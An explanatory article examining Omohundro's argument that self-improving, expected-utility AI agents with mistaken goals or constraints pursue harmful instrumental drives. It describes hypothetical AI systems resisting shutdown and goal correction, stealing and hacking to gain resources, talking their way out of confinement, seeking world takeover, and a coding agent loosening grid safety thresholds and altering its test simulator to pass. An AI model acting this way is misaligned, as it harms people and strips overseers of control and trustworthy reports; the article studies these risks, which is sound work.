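# Risks from self-improving AI agents that follow exact decision rules under mistaken constraints

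## The agent, its goal and its constraints

Several of the best-known arguments about danger from artificial intelligence concern a machine that makes every choice by an explicit rule and can redesign itself. According to these arguments, if its builders misstate its goal or constraints, the machine will carry out the mistake exactly as written, resist correction, and gather the means to carry it out on a larger scale. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its standard form in talks and papers from 2007 and 2008. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about it, partly because it combines claims from economics, logic and engineering, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

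### Two rules for choosing

An agent is anything that picks actions to bring something about. A *formal agent* is one whose choices all follow from an explicit rule, which may be based on expected utility or logical deduction.

Expected-utility choice comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out a theory of rational choice between gambles with known odds, and later authors extended it to cases where nobody knows the odds. Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, a talk of September 2007, took that theory as the model of an advanced AI. An agent of this sort has two components and keeps them strictly apart. Its *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number saying how much the agent prefers it. Its probabilities express its beliefs, including how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action. The *expected utility* of an action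 is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

In the formula, a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The agent takes the available action with the highest expected utility. It then updates its probabilities based on what happened, but its utility function doesn't change.

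Suppose a chess-playing robot has a utility function equal to the number of games it wins, and it can enter one of two tournaments on the same day. It is certain to win 5 games at the local one. The other is a train ride away. If the train runs, which has a probability of 0.7, the robot wins 8 games there; otherwise it wins none. The local tournament has an expected utility of 5, and the distant one has 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6, so the robot chooses the distant one. It would choose the local one if the probability of the train running were below 0.625. The robot ignores anything that doesn't change the number of games it wins, such as whether the local club spent a year preparing for its visit, or whether it takes the last train seat from a surgeon on the way to an operation.

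In the tournament example, winning games is the robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Catching the train is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because that helps it win.

In the full theory, each outcome is a whole future, and the sum covers every future that might follow from an action. No real machine could compute this sum exactly for anything much richer than a toy problem, and Omohundro conceded in 2007 that the central practical question was how to approximate it with limited computing power.

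A logical agent starts from stated premises about the world, draws conclusions from them using rules of inference, and holds its goal as a proposition, a sentence that is either true or false. It looks for an action that, together with the premises, implies the goal. For example, if one premise is "if the queen moves to h7, Black is checkmated" and the goal is "Black is checkmated", the agent can pick out the queen move in a single step of inference. It judges each action only by whether it yields a proof of the goal, without using weights or averages.

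In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (2003) link this design to the qualification problem, the old difficulty that no set of logical rules can capture everything relevant to a situation. The rule "If the kettle is on, the water boils" needs an exception for power cuts, another for an empty kettle, and so on without end. They consider probabilistic systems better suited to open-ended environments. The logical version still matters to the risk argument because it shows most clearly what it means to follow a rule exactly. Deduction does not correct a false premise, so a series of valid steps can lead from one to a false conclusion. Richard Loosemore, a critic of the risk arguments, coined the name *canonical logical AI* for the logic-based, utility-maximising design that he thinks those arguments assume.

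### Where a constraint can sit

A *constraint* is a condition meant to limit what an agent does. The *specification* is the goal and constraints as written, rather than as intended. Designers can put a constraint in three places, and for an expected-utility agent each place corresponds to a different part of the formula.

A constraint can be a term in the goal, in which case it changes U. The designers of the chess robot might set its utility at games won minus 1,000 for every person it injures. The robot's goal then gives it a reason to avoid injuring people, but enough extra wins can outweigh that reason. If injuring one person would bring 1,001 extra wins, utility goes up by one and the rule selects the injury. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, describes another constraint of this type, in which the goal includes a kind of revulsion at changing one's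 own source code.

A hard rule on actions limits which actions the agent can choose, without changing U. The agent excludes every action the rule forbids and picks the best of the rest, so it won't take a forbidden action however many wins that action would bring. What the rule prevents therefore depends on how it describes the forbidden actions. For example, "Never strike a person" still allows the robot to lock up its opponent's coach.

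A fence is a constraint that somebody imposes on the agent from outside, such as a locked room, an off switch, or an operating system that denies a program access to its own code. It isn't part of the agent's utility function or any list of forbidden acts, so it affects the agent's decisions only by changing the probabilities of outcomes. For example, an attempt to open a locked door will probably fail. If the agent finds a way past the fence, its decision rule doesn't penalize using it.

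Doubts about constraints on AI are older than Omohundro's work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes the statistician I. J. Good's 1970 response to the proposal to keep a hand on the power switch. Good answered that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a similar point about physical confinement in 1993. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, over the years, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release.

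A *mistaken constraint* is one that, followed exactly as written, permits or requires something its designers would have forbidden. A revulsion at self-modification permits such a thing if Omohundro is right that the agent could leave its own code untouched and build a second machine to run the improved program. Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which Muehlhauser's timeline includes, describes a constraint that requires the harm. Its robots are ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they do so by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising the people who resist.

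### Self-improvement

In *self-improvement*, an agent changes its own program or hardware to reach its goals better. In Omohundro's fullest description, from a talk in November 2007, such a system has a model of its own program, the language that program uses, the hardware it runs on and the logic it reasons with. It can watch its own code run, reason about possible changes, and alter any part of itself. When a company trains a better model to replace an old one, the engineers make the change, so this is not self-improvement. "Better" means better by the agent's present goal, so a revision that made the chess robot kinder but slightly worse at chess would not count as an improvement.

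### From Good to the chess robot

The idea that machines might improve machines was in print by 1959, when, according to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good wrote that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one. Good's famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Omohundro quoted this remark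 in his 2007 talks without the condition, which appears in an excerpt from a later book on the e-book site Bookmate.

A thought experiment credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, shows how an AI that chooses its own means can do great harm in pursuit of a harmless goal. An AI is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and turns the whole Earth into computers to do it. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different wording. If a proof has a utility of 1 and no proof has a utility of 0, the expected utility of any plan is the probability that it ends in a proof. As Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, that probability falls if the machine lets people use any of the planet's resources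 for something else. If filling another province with computers would raise the probability from 0.9990 to 0.9991, the rule selects that plan, because the utility function gives no weight to the people who live there.

Minsky's view of the general danger is better documented. Minsky (1984), in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, wrote that the ultimate risk is designing goal-achieving programs that make themselves steadily more powerful. He thought "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough to make such machines put their goals ahead of ours.

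The Riemann hypothesis is no longer open. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and specialists confirmed it the next day. The thought experiment does not depend on the conjecture being unsolved, because it works with any goal for which more computing power always helps a little.

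Omohundro supplied the general theory in two papers. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) accompanied a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. It claimed that self-improvement pushes systems of every kind towards one architecture, the rational agent of economics. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), a shorter and much better-known paper, followed at a conference in Memphis in early 2008. It defined a *basic drive* as an instrumental goal that almost any final goal gives rise to unless something counteracts it. The term does not imply urges or feelings.

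That paper opens with a question: "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" This is the tournament-playing robot, and its only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the goal is to win games against good players. The robot has no instructions about staying switched on, making money or leaving people alone. Omohundro claims that it will nevertheless resist being unplugged, break into other computers and steal.

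Like the robot, an ordinary chess program maximises something, but its actions are legal moves and its outcomes are board positions, so its calculations cannot take being unplugged into account. The robot's utility function ranges over the future of the world, and its actions include anything that its body and network connection allow. Its goal also refers to real games. Omohundro notes in the 2008 talk that if the designers had written "make the counter of games won as large as possible", the robot could skip the chess and increase the counter.

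Readers have sometimes confused the robot with the program. A critical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), treats the paper as being about the kinds of AI that already exist. That reading has some basis, since Omohundro told the Memphis audience that the argument covered every system discussed at the conference, including neural networks and theorem provers. But it covered them only once they had become sufficiently powerful.

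### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the whole argument fits into five premises and a conclusion.

1. Self-improvement makes agents exactly rational. An agent that can rewrite itself will remove its departures from expected-utility choice, because they leave it open to losses such as *money pumps*, series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent and together leave it worse off by its own lights.
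2. The specification contains a mistake. Somewhere in the goal and constraints as written, there is something that permits or requires what the authors would have forbidden.
3. The agent follows the specification as written, and not as its authors meant it.
4. Almost any final goal yields drives to survive and to acquire resources.
5. The agent protects its goal from change, mistake included. The name for this tendency is *goal preservation*.

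Therefore, serious harm is likely by default.

Omohundro argues at length for premises 1, 4 and 5. In his papers, he mostly assumes premises 2 and 3 without stating them, as in his example of a robot whose utility function gives murder no negative weight and which acts accordingly. Minsky's remark about careless design comes closer to stating premise 2 explicitly.

If only premises 2 and 3 were true, the machine would do something wrong, and its owners would switch it off and correct the specification. This is a familiar engineering problem. Under premise 4, the owners might not be able to switch the machine off, and under premise 5, they might not be able to correct the specification. Premise 4 also explains why the damage might spread well beyond the original task. Premise 1 makes it possible to predict the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built, by working out which action has the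 highest expected utility.

Premise 4 is now usually called the instrumental convergence thesis, and has drawn the most technical work. Turner proves versions of it under stated conditions and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines a closely related argument from the usefulness of power to a significant existential risk. Thorstad contends that neither the informal defences of the thesis nor the theorems establish a version strong enough to support that conclusion.

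The conclusion holds only "by default", because a drive in Omohundro's sense operates unless something explicitly counteracts it. With the 2013 version of the chess robot, Omohundro proposes writing concern for others into the utility function and building laws and enforcement around the machines, as societies do around people. The conclusion applies when designers do neither, or when they try but get the wording wrong.

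## Whether self-improvement leads to exact rationality

Omohundro argues for premise 1, that self-improvement makes agents exactly rational, by first noting that irrational preferences waste resources and then presenting a theorem about agents that waste none.

### How irrational preferences waste resources

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms, conditions that they thought any rational person's preferences would meet. Omohundro thought this was a weak basis for predicting machines, because an AI that evolved in some complicated way might not satisfy any such axioms. He argued instead from "vulnerabilities", which he defined as anything in an agent that uses up its resources without benefit by the agent's own standards.

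An agent with circular preferences can spend all its money travelling in a loop. Suppose it prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and will pay $5 for the drive to a city it prefers. If it starts in Palo Alto with $100, it is back there with $85 after three drives. After twenty, it is in Berkeley with no money and still prefers Palo Alto. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(San Francisco) > U(Palo Alto), U(Berkeley) > U(San Francisco) and U(Palo Alto) > U(Berkeley), which would make U(Palo Alto) larger than itself. If someone sells the agent its rides and keeps the $5 each time, the loop is called a money pump.

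An agent can lose money in a similar way if its probabilities are inconsistent. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together cost it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives a horse a probability of 0.6 of winning and also a probability of 0.6 of losing. A ticket that pays $10 if the horse wins is then worth 0.6 × $10 = $6 to the agent, and so is a ticket that pays $10 if the horse loses. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $12. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $2 whether or not the horse wins. If the two probabilities were 0.4 each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for $8 and collect $10. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit this way when the probabilities add up to 1.

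Evolution and markets also select against irrationality, but only where something is currently exploiting it. Omohundro's example is a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring, and the flaw would have disappeared. But a self-improving machine can search its own code for flaws that nothing has exploited yet. Omohundro therefore expected the economic theory to describe AI much better than it describes people.

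The final step is a theorem. In Omohundro's version, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. He was a little more cautious about real machines. In the *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he predicted that self-improving systems will try to come "as close as possible" to rationality. In Memphis the next year, he said that a machine would have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities if that was "not too expensive". *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his work, objects that even this goes beyond the theorem, because the fact that an agent will lose something in certain circumstances does not directly imply that it will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser.

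### The axioms behind the theorem

The original theorem concerns preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
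- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and will keep Y when the chance is low enough.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, then, as Levine (2026) states the result in *Math for AI safety*, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

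Σ L(ω) × u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) × u(ω)

Here ω is an outcome and L(ω) is its probability under lottery L. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. If an agent violates any of the axioms, no utility function fits its preferences.

The theorem does not mention losses or exploitation, so to get from "nobody can exploit this agent" to "this agent maximises expected utility", Omohundro needs a separate exploit for each axiom. The drive around San Francisco Bay is the exploit for transitivity. For independence, suppose an agent prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket, yet prefers "a bus ticket if the coin lands heads" to "a train ticket if the coin lands heads". It holds the train gamble and pays $1 to swap it for the bus gamble. If the coin lands heads, it gets a bus ticket and pays another $1 to swap that for a train ticket. Compared with never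 trading, it has lost $2 on heads and $1 on tails.

The Dutch book argument supports none of the four axioms, because it constrains only an agent's probabilities. An agent with coherent probabilities can still have circular preferences.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) argues that an agent can't be exploited for violating continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, another penny to avoid a 1% risk, another to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. Each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the loss is not guaranteed, though the behaviour may look foolish. A system that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave this way. Bales thinks the argument from exploitation can survive this, because a modeller can assume continuity for convenience or use a weaker formal model that does without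 it.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Completeness is harder to justify. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for the claim that any agent which is not an expected-utility maximiser is liable to act against its own interests. He found that none of them establishes this claim. Some do not concern losses, and the Dutch book arguments cover only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also found that Omohundro's 2007 paper overlooks completeness. It assumes that an agent without preference loops must rank all its options, but such an agent may have no view on how two of them compare.

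Completeness rules out *preferential gaps*, which are different from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if someone adds a dollar to it. An agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg.

A money pump against such an agent needs three options. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the other two. It owns A, and knows in advance that a trader will offer B for A and then, if it accepts, A− for B. It has no preference in either trade, so it may accept both and end up with the egg alone when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

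Thornley answers with a rule that the agent must never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, the rule forbids A−, so the agent keeps B, the album. It loses nothing by following the rule, because it never preferred A− to B.

The rule could hurt the agent only if it sometimes forced the agent to act against a preference. Thornley proves that this cannot happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule forbids Y, so the agent must choose Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

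The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended the pump in a 2022 book. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, so an option it gave up earlier cannot make A− a bad choice now. The mistake must then lie in the first trade. Gustafsson uses this principle to build a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to take a loss. His arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they depend on his argument for it. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's principle is about what rationality requires, whereas a prediction about AI depends on whether advanced machines will in fact ignore options they have turned down. A machine has an obvious reason not to ignore them, since remembering them protects it from the pump. This seems right, though the protection requires the machine to keep a record of the options it has refused.

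Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, also describes agents that depart from expected utility but coordinate their successive choices so that nobody can money-pump them, and the computation remains manageable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen turned Thornley's argument into a formal choice rule in 2023, and that many decision theorists do not regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. Doubts about completeness go back to the 1950s. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists ordinary reasons why a comparison might go unresolved, including a lack of time and the amount of computation required, both of which would affect a machine.

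However, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options must give up either independence or negative dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Negative dominance seems hard to deny, and it is compatible with independence when preferences are complete.

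Some readers thought Thornley had attacked a claim that nobody held. One commenter on the post observed that a very powerful AI could violate the axioms in a single trivial case that never comes up, without affecting the argument about risk. Thornley replied that he was disputing the weaker claim that every agent which isn't an expected-utility maximiser would choose a worse course over a better one in at least one situation. The commenter also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences.

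*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a small-scale example. Building on Thornley's theorem about shutdown, Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to have no preference between histories of different lengths. The agents chose the length of the game almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had. Thorstad points out that such agents can miss coins they could have collected. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, an ordinary agent presses the button when that lets it collect more coins. An agent trained to have no preference about length presses it about half the time, however many extra coins it could get. The agent doesn't regard this as a loss, but a developer who wanted coins would, and might train the agent to have the missing preference. Developers' goals can therefore push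 agents towards complete preferences for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

Developers may also have reasons to keep the gaps in an agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting the human judgements that companies use to train AI, because it makes people choose even between options they find incomparable, and a perfectly rational person can then look irrational in the data.

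### Whether immunity is worth its cost

An agent might be open to exploitation but have little reason to fix it. Bales notes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the kind of preference loop that Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies compete hard and have strong incentives to decide well. If they still vote, either the loops do little damage in practice or voting has benefits that outweigh them.

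Bales thinks the same could hold for an advanced AI. A money pump harms the AI only if somebody operates it, and that person has to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Satisfying the axioms also would not protect the AI from fraud, threats or a trader who knows the market better. It might gain more from the same effort by learning about finance than by making its preferences consistent.

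Bales also raises a problem for self-improvement. The agent that drives around the Bay can only build a successor without the loop by dropping one of its three preferences. Suppose the successor prefers Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto, and therefore Berkeley to Palo Alto. It will pay to get from Palo Alto to Berkeley, even though the original agent prefers Palo Alto. An improvement, in Omohundro's sense, has to be better by the agent's present goal, and for an agent with circular preferences a repair partly fails that test. The repair can still be worthwhile, because an agent that actually lives near the Bay loses all of its $100 without it. But an agent that never expects to meet the loop has little reason to make the change.

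The argument from competition also has limits. As Levine presents it, agents with inconsistent preferences end up poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites economic work in which competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility, and other work in which such preferences are stable under evolution.

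The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a more modest claim, that sufficiently optimised agents will *appear* coherent to people, because a much more capable system will probably have found and removed any mistake simple enough for a human to predict. Bales accepts something close to this. He expects the risk of exploitation to push AI systems towards expected-utility choice without making them follow it exactly. He expects this pressure to be strongest in situations that they often meet and where somebody might really exploit them.

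### Limited computing power

In a 2012 book chapter, Omohundro calculated how much computation exact rationality would require. An agent with S possible sensations and A possible actions that plans N steps ahead needs about N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ computational steps to find the best action directly. With ten sensations, ten actions and a plan of twenty steps, that is 2 × 10⁴¹ computational steps. A computer doing 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about six quadrillion years to make one choice.

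Omohundro therefore defined a *rationally-shaped system*, which is the best machine that a given amount of computing power allows. Something else, the shaper, designs it. The shaper is fully rational, with a utility function U and probabilities P, and it chooses from a set C of limited machines. Each machine has an internal state x, a rule T that updates the state after every sensation, and a rule A that turns the state into an action. The shaper picks the pair of rules in C that maximises

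Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N))

where S₁ to S_N are the machine's successive sensations and the sum runs over every possible sequence of them.

The best design depends on how much computing power is available. With almost none, the best machine repeats one fixed action, such as moving left in a world that consists of a line with a reward at the left end. With a little more, it reacts to what it currently senses. With more still, it learns in simple ways, such as trying two slot-machine levers until it is fairly sure which one pays better. The next designs plan using a model of the world, then reason about their own reasoning, and then redesign themselves completely. Fully rational systems come last, at levels of computing power above those that favor self-improving machines.

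Extra computing power usually brings smaller and smaller gains, and a shaper should stop adding it when the gain from the next unit no longer justifies the resources it uses. Omohundro uses this to explain why small-brained insects persist alongside mammals. The same reasoning counts against premise 1 as stated in the previous section, because a self-improving machine that must spend resources on computing would usually do best to stop short of exact rationality. The definition also assumes a fully rational shaper. Real shapers, whether engineers or an earlier version of the machine, have limits, and the definition gives no reason to expect them to find the best machine in the set.

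*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a 2022 result by Camara, which shows that an agent can work out rational choices in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. In the harder cases, the agent can either approximately maximise its utility function and violate the axioms of rational choice, or obey the axioms and give up even approximate success at its original goal. Omohundro's agent wants to be rational only because that serves its goal, so it should accept the violations.

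Researchers have also relaxed the idea of exploitability to suit limited machines. An agent with completely coherent probabilities would have to give every provable mathematical statement a probability of 1, including those nobody has proved yet, and no real machine can do that. Levine describes an alternative called logical induction, in which the agent prices mathematical statements as if they were stocks and adjusts the prices as proofs come in. The agent must prevent any trader with bounded risk and limited to polynomial-time computation from making unlimited profits from it, though traders may still make some.

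A bounded agent may even benefit from deliberately departing from expected utility. Levine contrasts the utility maximiser with the *active predictor*, a model from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution g over the observations the agent would like to receive. Such an agent looks for a policy that makes its observations unsurprising under g. For example, an animal whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C will put on a coat if it is cold. On its own, this is ordinary expected-utility choice, with utility Σ log g(x), where x is each observation in turn. But the active predictor also credits a policy for the information the agent expects to gain from its next observations. An exact maximiser values information only for its later use, and needs a lot of planning to work out what that use will be. Crediting information directly substitutes for this planning and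 takes less computation.

### What the theorem predicts

Even if a machine did maximise expected utility exactly, we could not predict its behaviour from that alone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this argument in 2018, and Bales illustrates it with an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. These trades maximise expected utility if the agent wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump.

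Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives positive utility to the actions the agent took and zero to everything else. For example, a machine that does nothing maximises a utility function that rewards doing nothing.

If preferences can be about times and whole histories, Omohundro's theorem rules out no behavior, because every apparent loss can be explained as something the agent preferred. The theorem rules out a great deal if preferences are only about things like cities and money, but applying it to future machines then requires an argument that their preferences will be of that kind.

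Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, replied to Shah in 2021 that the arguments still show a force towards goal-directed behaviour, because an agent that departs from expected utility does worse by its own standards in at least some situations. This is reasonable for an agent that already has preferences about the world, but it does not show that an agent will have them, though training might supply them. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, uses an explicit objective, a numerical reward that scores their actions. He adds that the trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

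Bales thinks the argument needs further assumptions about the machine's utility function, for instance that it is simple, or that it covers long periods and large areas and is hard to satisfy. The chess robot's goal is of the second kind, since it does not limit where or when the robot should win games, or how many. Predictions about the machine's behavior may then depend more on these assumptions than on the expected-utility formula. Similarly, Omohundro claims in his 2012 chapter that the basic drives affect bounded systems almost as strongly as fully rational ones, because almost any goal takes resources to achieve. If this is correct, the argument about risk does not require exact rationality, but it still requires machines whose goals concern the outside world and are difficult to satisfy.

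## How a mistaken constraint turns into harm

Under Premise 2, the specification contains a mistake. Most software mistakes cause small failures that somebody notices and fixes. The harm from a mistaken constraint depends on the kind of mistake and on how many ways the agent can find to exploit it.

### Five kinds of mistake

Designers can get a specification wrong in at least five ways:

- *Omission*: the goal leaves out something the designers value, as the original chess robot's goal leaves out people and their property.
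- *Wrong boundary*: a term or rule covers the wrong set of cases, like the rule against striking people that still allowed the robot to lock up a coach.
- *Wrong weight*: the goal includes the right thing but counts it for too little, like the penalty for injuries that enough extra wins could outweigh.
- *Proxy*: the goal refers to something measurable that stands in for the real aim, as a counter stands in for games won, or smiling faces for happiness.
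- *Conflict*: two rules require incompatible actions in a case nobody foresaw. If the robot must finish every game it starts and must leave the building when the fire alarm sounds, an alarm in the middle of a game makes it break one of the rules.

One instruction can contain several of these mistakes. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers a very powerful machine that must maximise pleasure. If the designers define pleasure as anything that works as a reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at maximum. The definition draws the boundary of pleasure in the wrong place, and the goal omits everything else people value.

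The same chapter gives reasons to expect mistakes. Philosophers have proposed general moral principles for more than two thousand years, and critics have found repugnant consequences in every set of principles proposed. People are also bad at describing what they want. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other photograph instead. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

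This is evidence against goals that people write out by hand. It is weaker evidence against a machine that learns preferences from what people do, since such a machine doesn't have to rely on their explanations. Muehlhauser and Helm consider learning from examples unsafe too, because the machine may pick up a coincidental pattern in the examples and will later face situations unlike any of them.

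Dangerous systems can arise without a mistake. Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, ranks seven kinds from bad to worse. The designers of a *sloppy* system meant it to be safe but designed it incorrectly. A *simplistic* system, such as the chess robot, has harmful consequences that nobody intended. The utility functions of the other five directly reward something harmful. *Greedy* systems get utility from controlling as much matter and usable energy as possible, *destructive* systems from using up energy as fast as possible, and *murderous* systems from destroying other systems. *Sadistic* systems get utility from thwarting other systems' goals, and *sadoprolific* systems from creating as many other systems as possible and thwarting their goals.

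Mistaken constraints mainly produce the first two kinds, although a misplaced minus sign could turn a system that values other agents' success into a sadistic one. Omohundro worries more about deliberate changes. He argues that once designs for powerful systems are widely available, a small edit to the utility function could produce any of the seven.

### Patching the chess robot

Omohundro's chess robot robs people at cash machines because money buys chess books, tutoring and computing power. Its designers could add a term to its goal that gives it low utility whenever it is within ten feet of a cash machine.

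Suppose a robbery gives the robot 8 units of utility, and being within ten feet of a cash machine takes away 10. A robbery at the machine then yields 8 − 10 = −2, which is worse than doing nothing. But the robot can stand eleven feet away and rob people as they leave. If this is a little harder and reduces its utility by 1, the robbery yields 8 − 1 = 7, so the robot does it.

A larger penalty doesn't prevent the robbery. At 10,000 units, robbery beside the machine becomes much worse for the robot, but robbery from eleven feet is still worth 7. Extending the boundary to a hundred feet changes where the robot waits, and also keeps it out of most shopping streets, where it might have legitimate business.

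Omohundro describes the designers trying further patches. When they add the value that stealing money is wrong, the robot steals something else or gets people's money in a way that doesn't count as stealing. When they add that taking things by force is wrong, it hires people to take them.

Each patch fails because it penalizes one route to money but leaves the robot's use for money unchanged. Let G be the utility the robot gains from having the money, and let cᵢ be the utility it loses by getting the money through route i, penalties included. The robot takes the route with the lowest cᵢ, as long as that is less than G. A patch raises the loss on one route, and the robot moves to the route with the next lowest loss. To stop the harm this way, the designers must find every harmful route with a loss below G and raise that loss, but a more capable robot has more routes available than they can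 think of.

The formula also suggests that a harmless option with a lower cost would make the designers' task easier. If the robot can earn the same money by giving chess lessons at a cost of 3, the designers only need to make every harmful route cost more than 3, instead of more than 8. But they still have to find all the harmful routes that cost less than 3.

Omohundro concludes that it is much easier to describe the behaviour we want than to anticipate all the behaviour we don't want. He suggests starting with systems that are allowed to run only on particular hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed energy budget. He accepts that these systems would be less powerful and less able to respond creatively to surprises.

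*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more realistic case. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. These changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designers could rule out this behaviour if they thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

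The paper supports this with a theorem about how much information a safe goal must contain. The designers describe what they value, and a highly capable agent then chooses the plan whose results score best on that description. For the result to be safe, the description needs at least roughly the number of bits it takes to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes it must cover so that at least one is attainable. For the coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything it will observe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the description might have to cover millions or billions of them.

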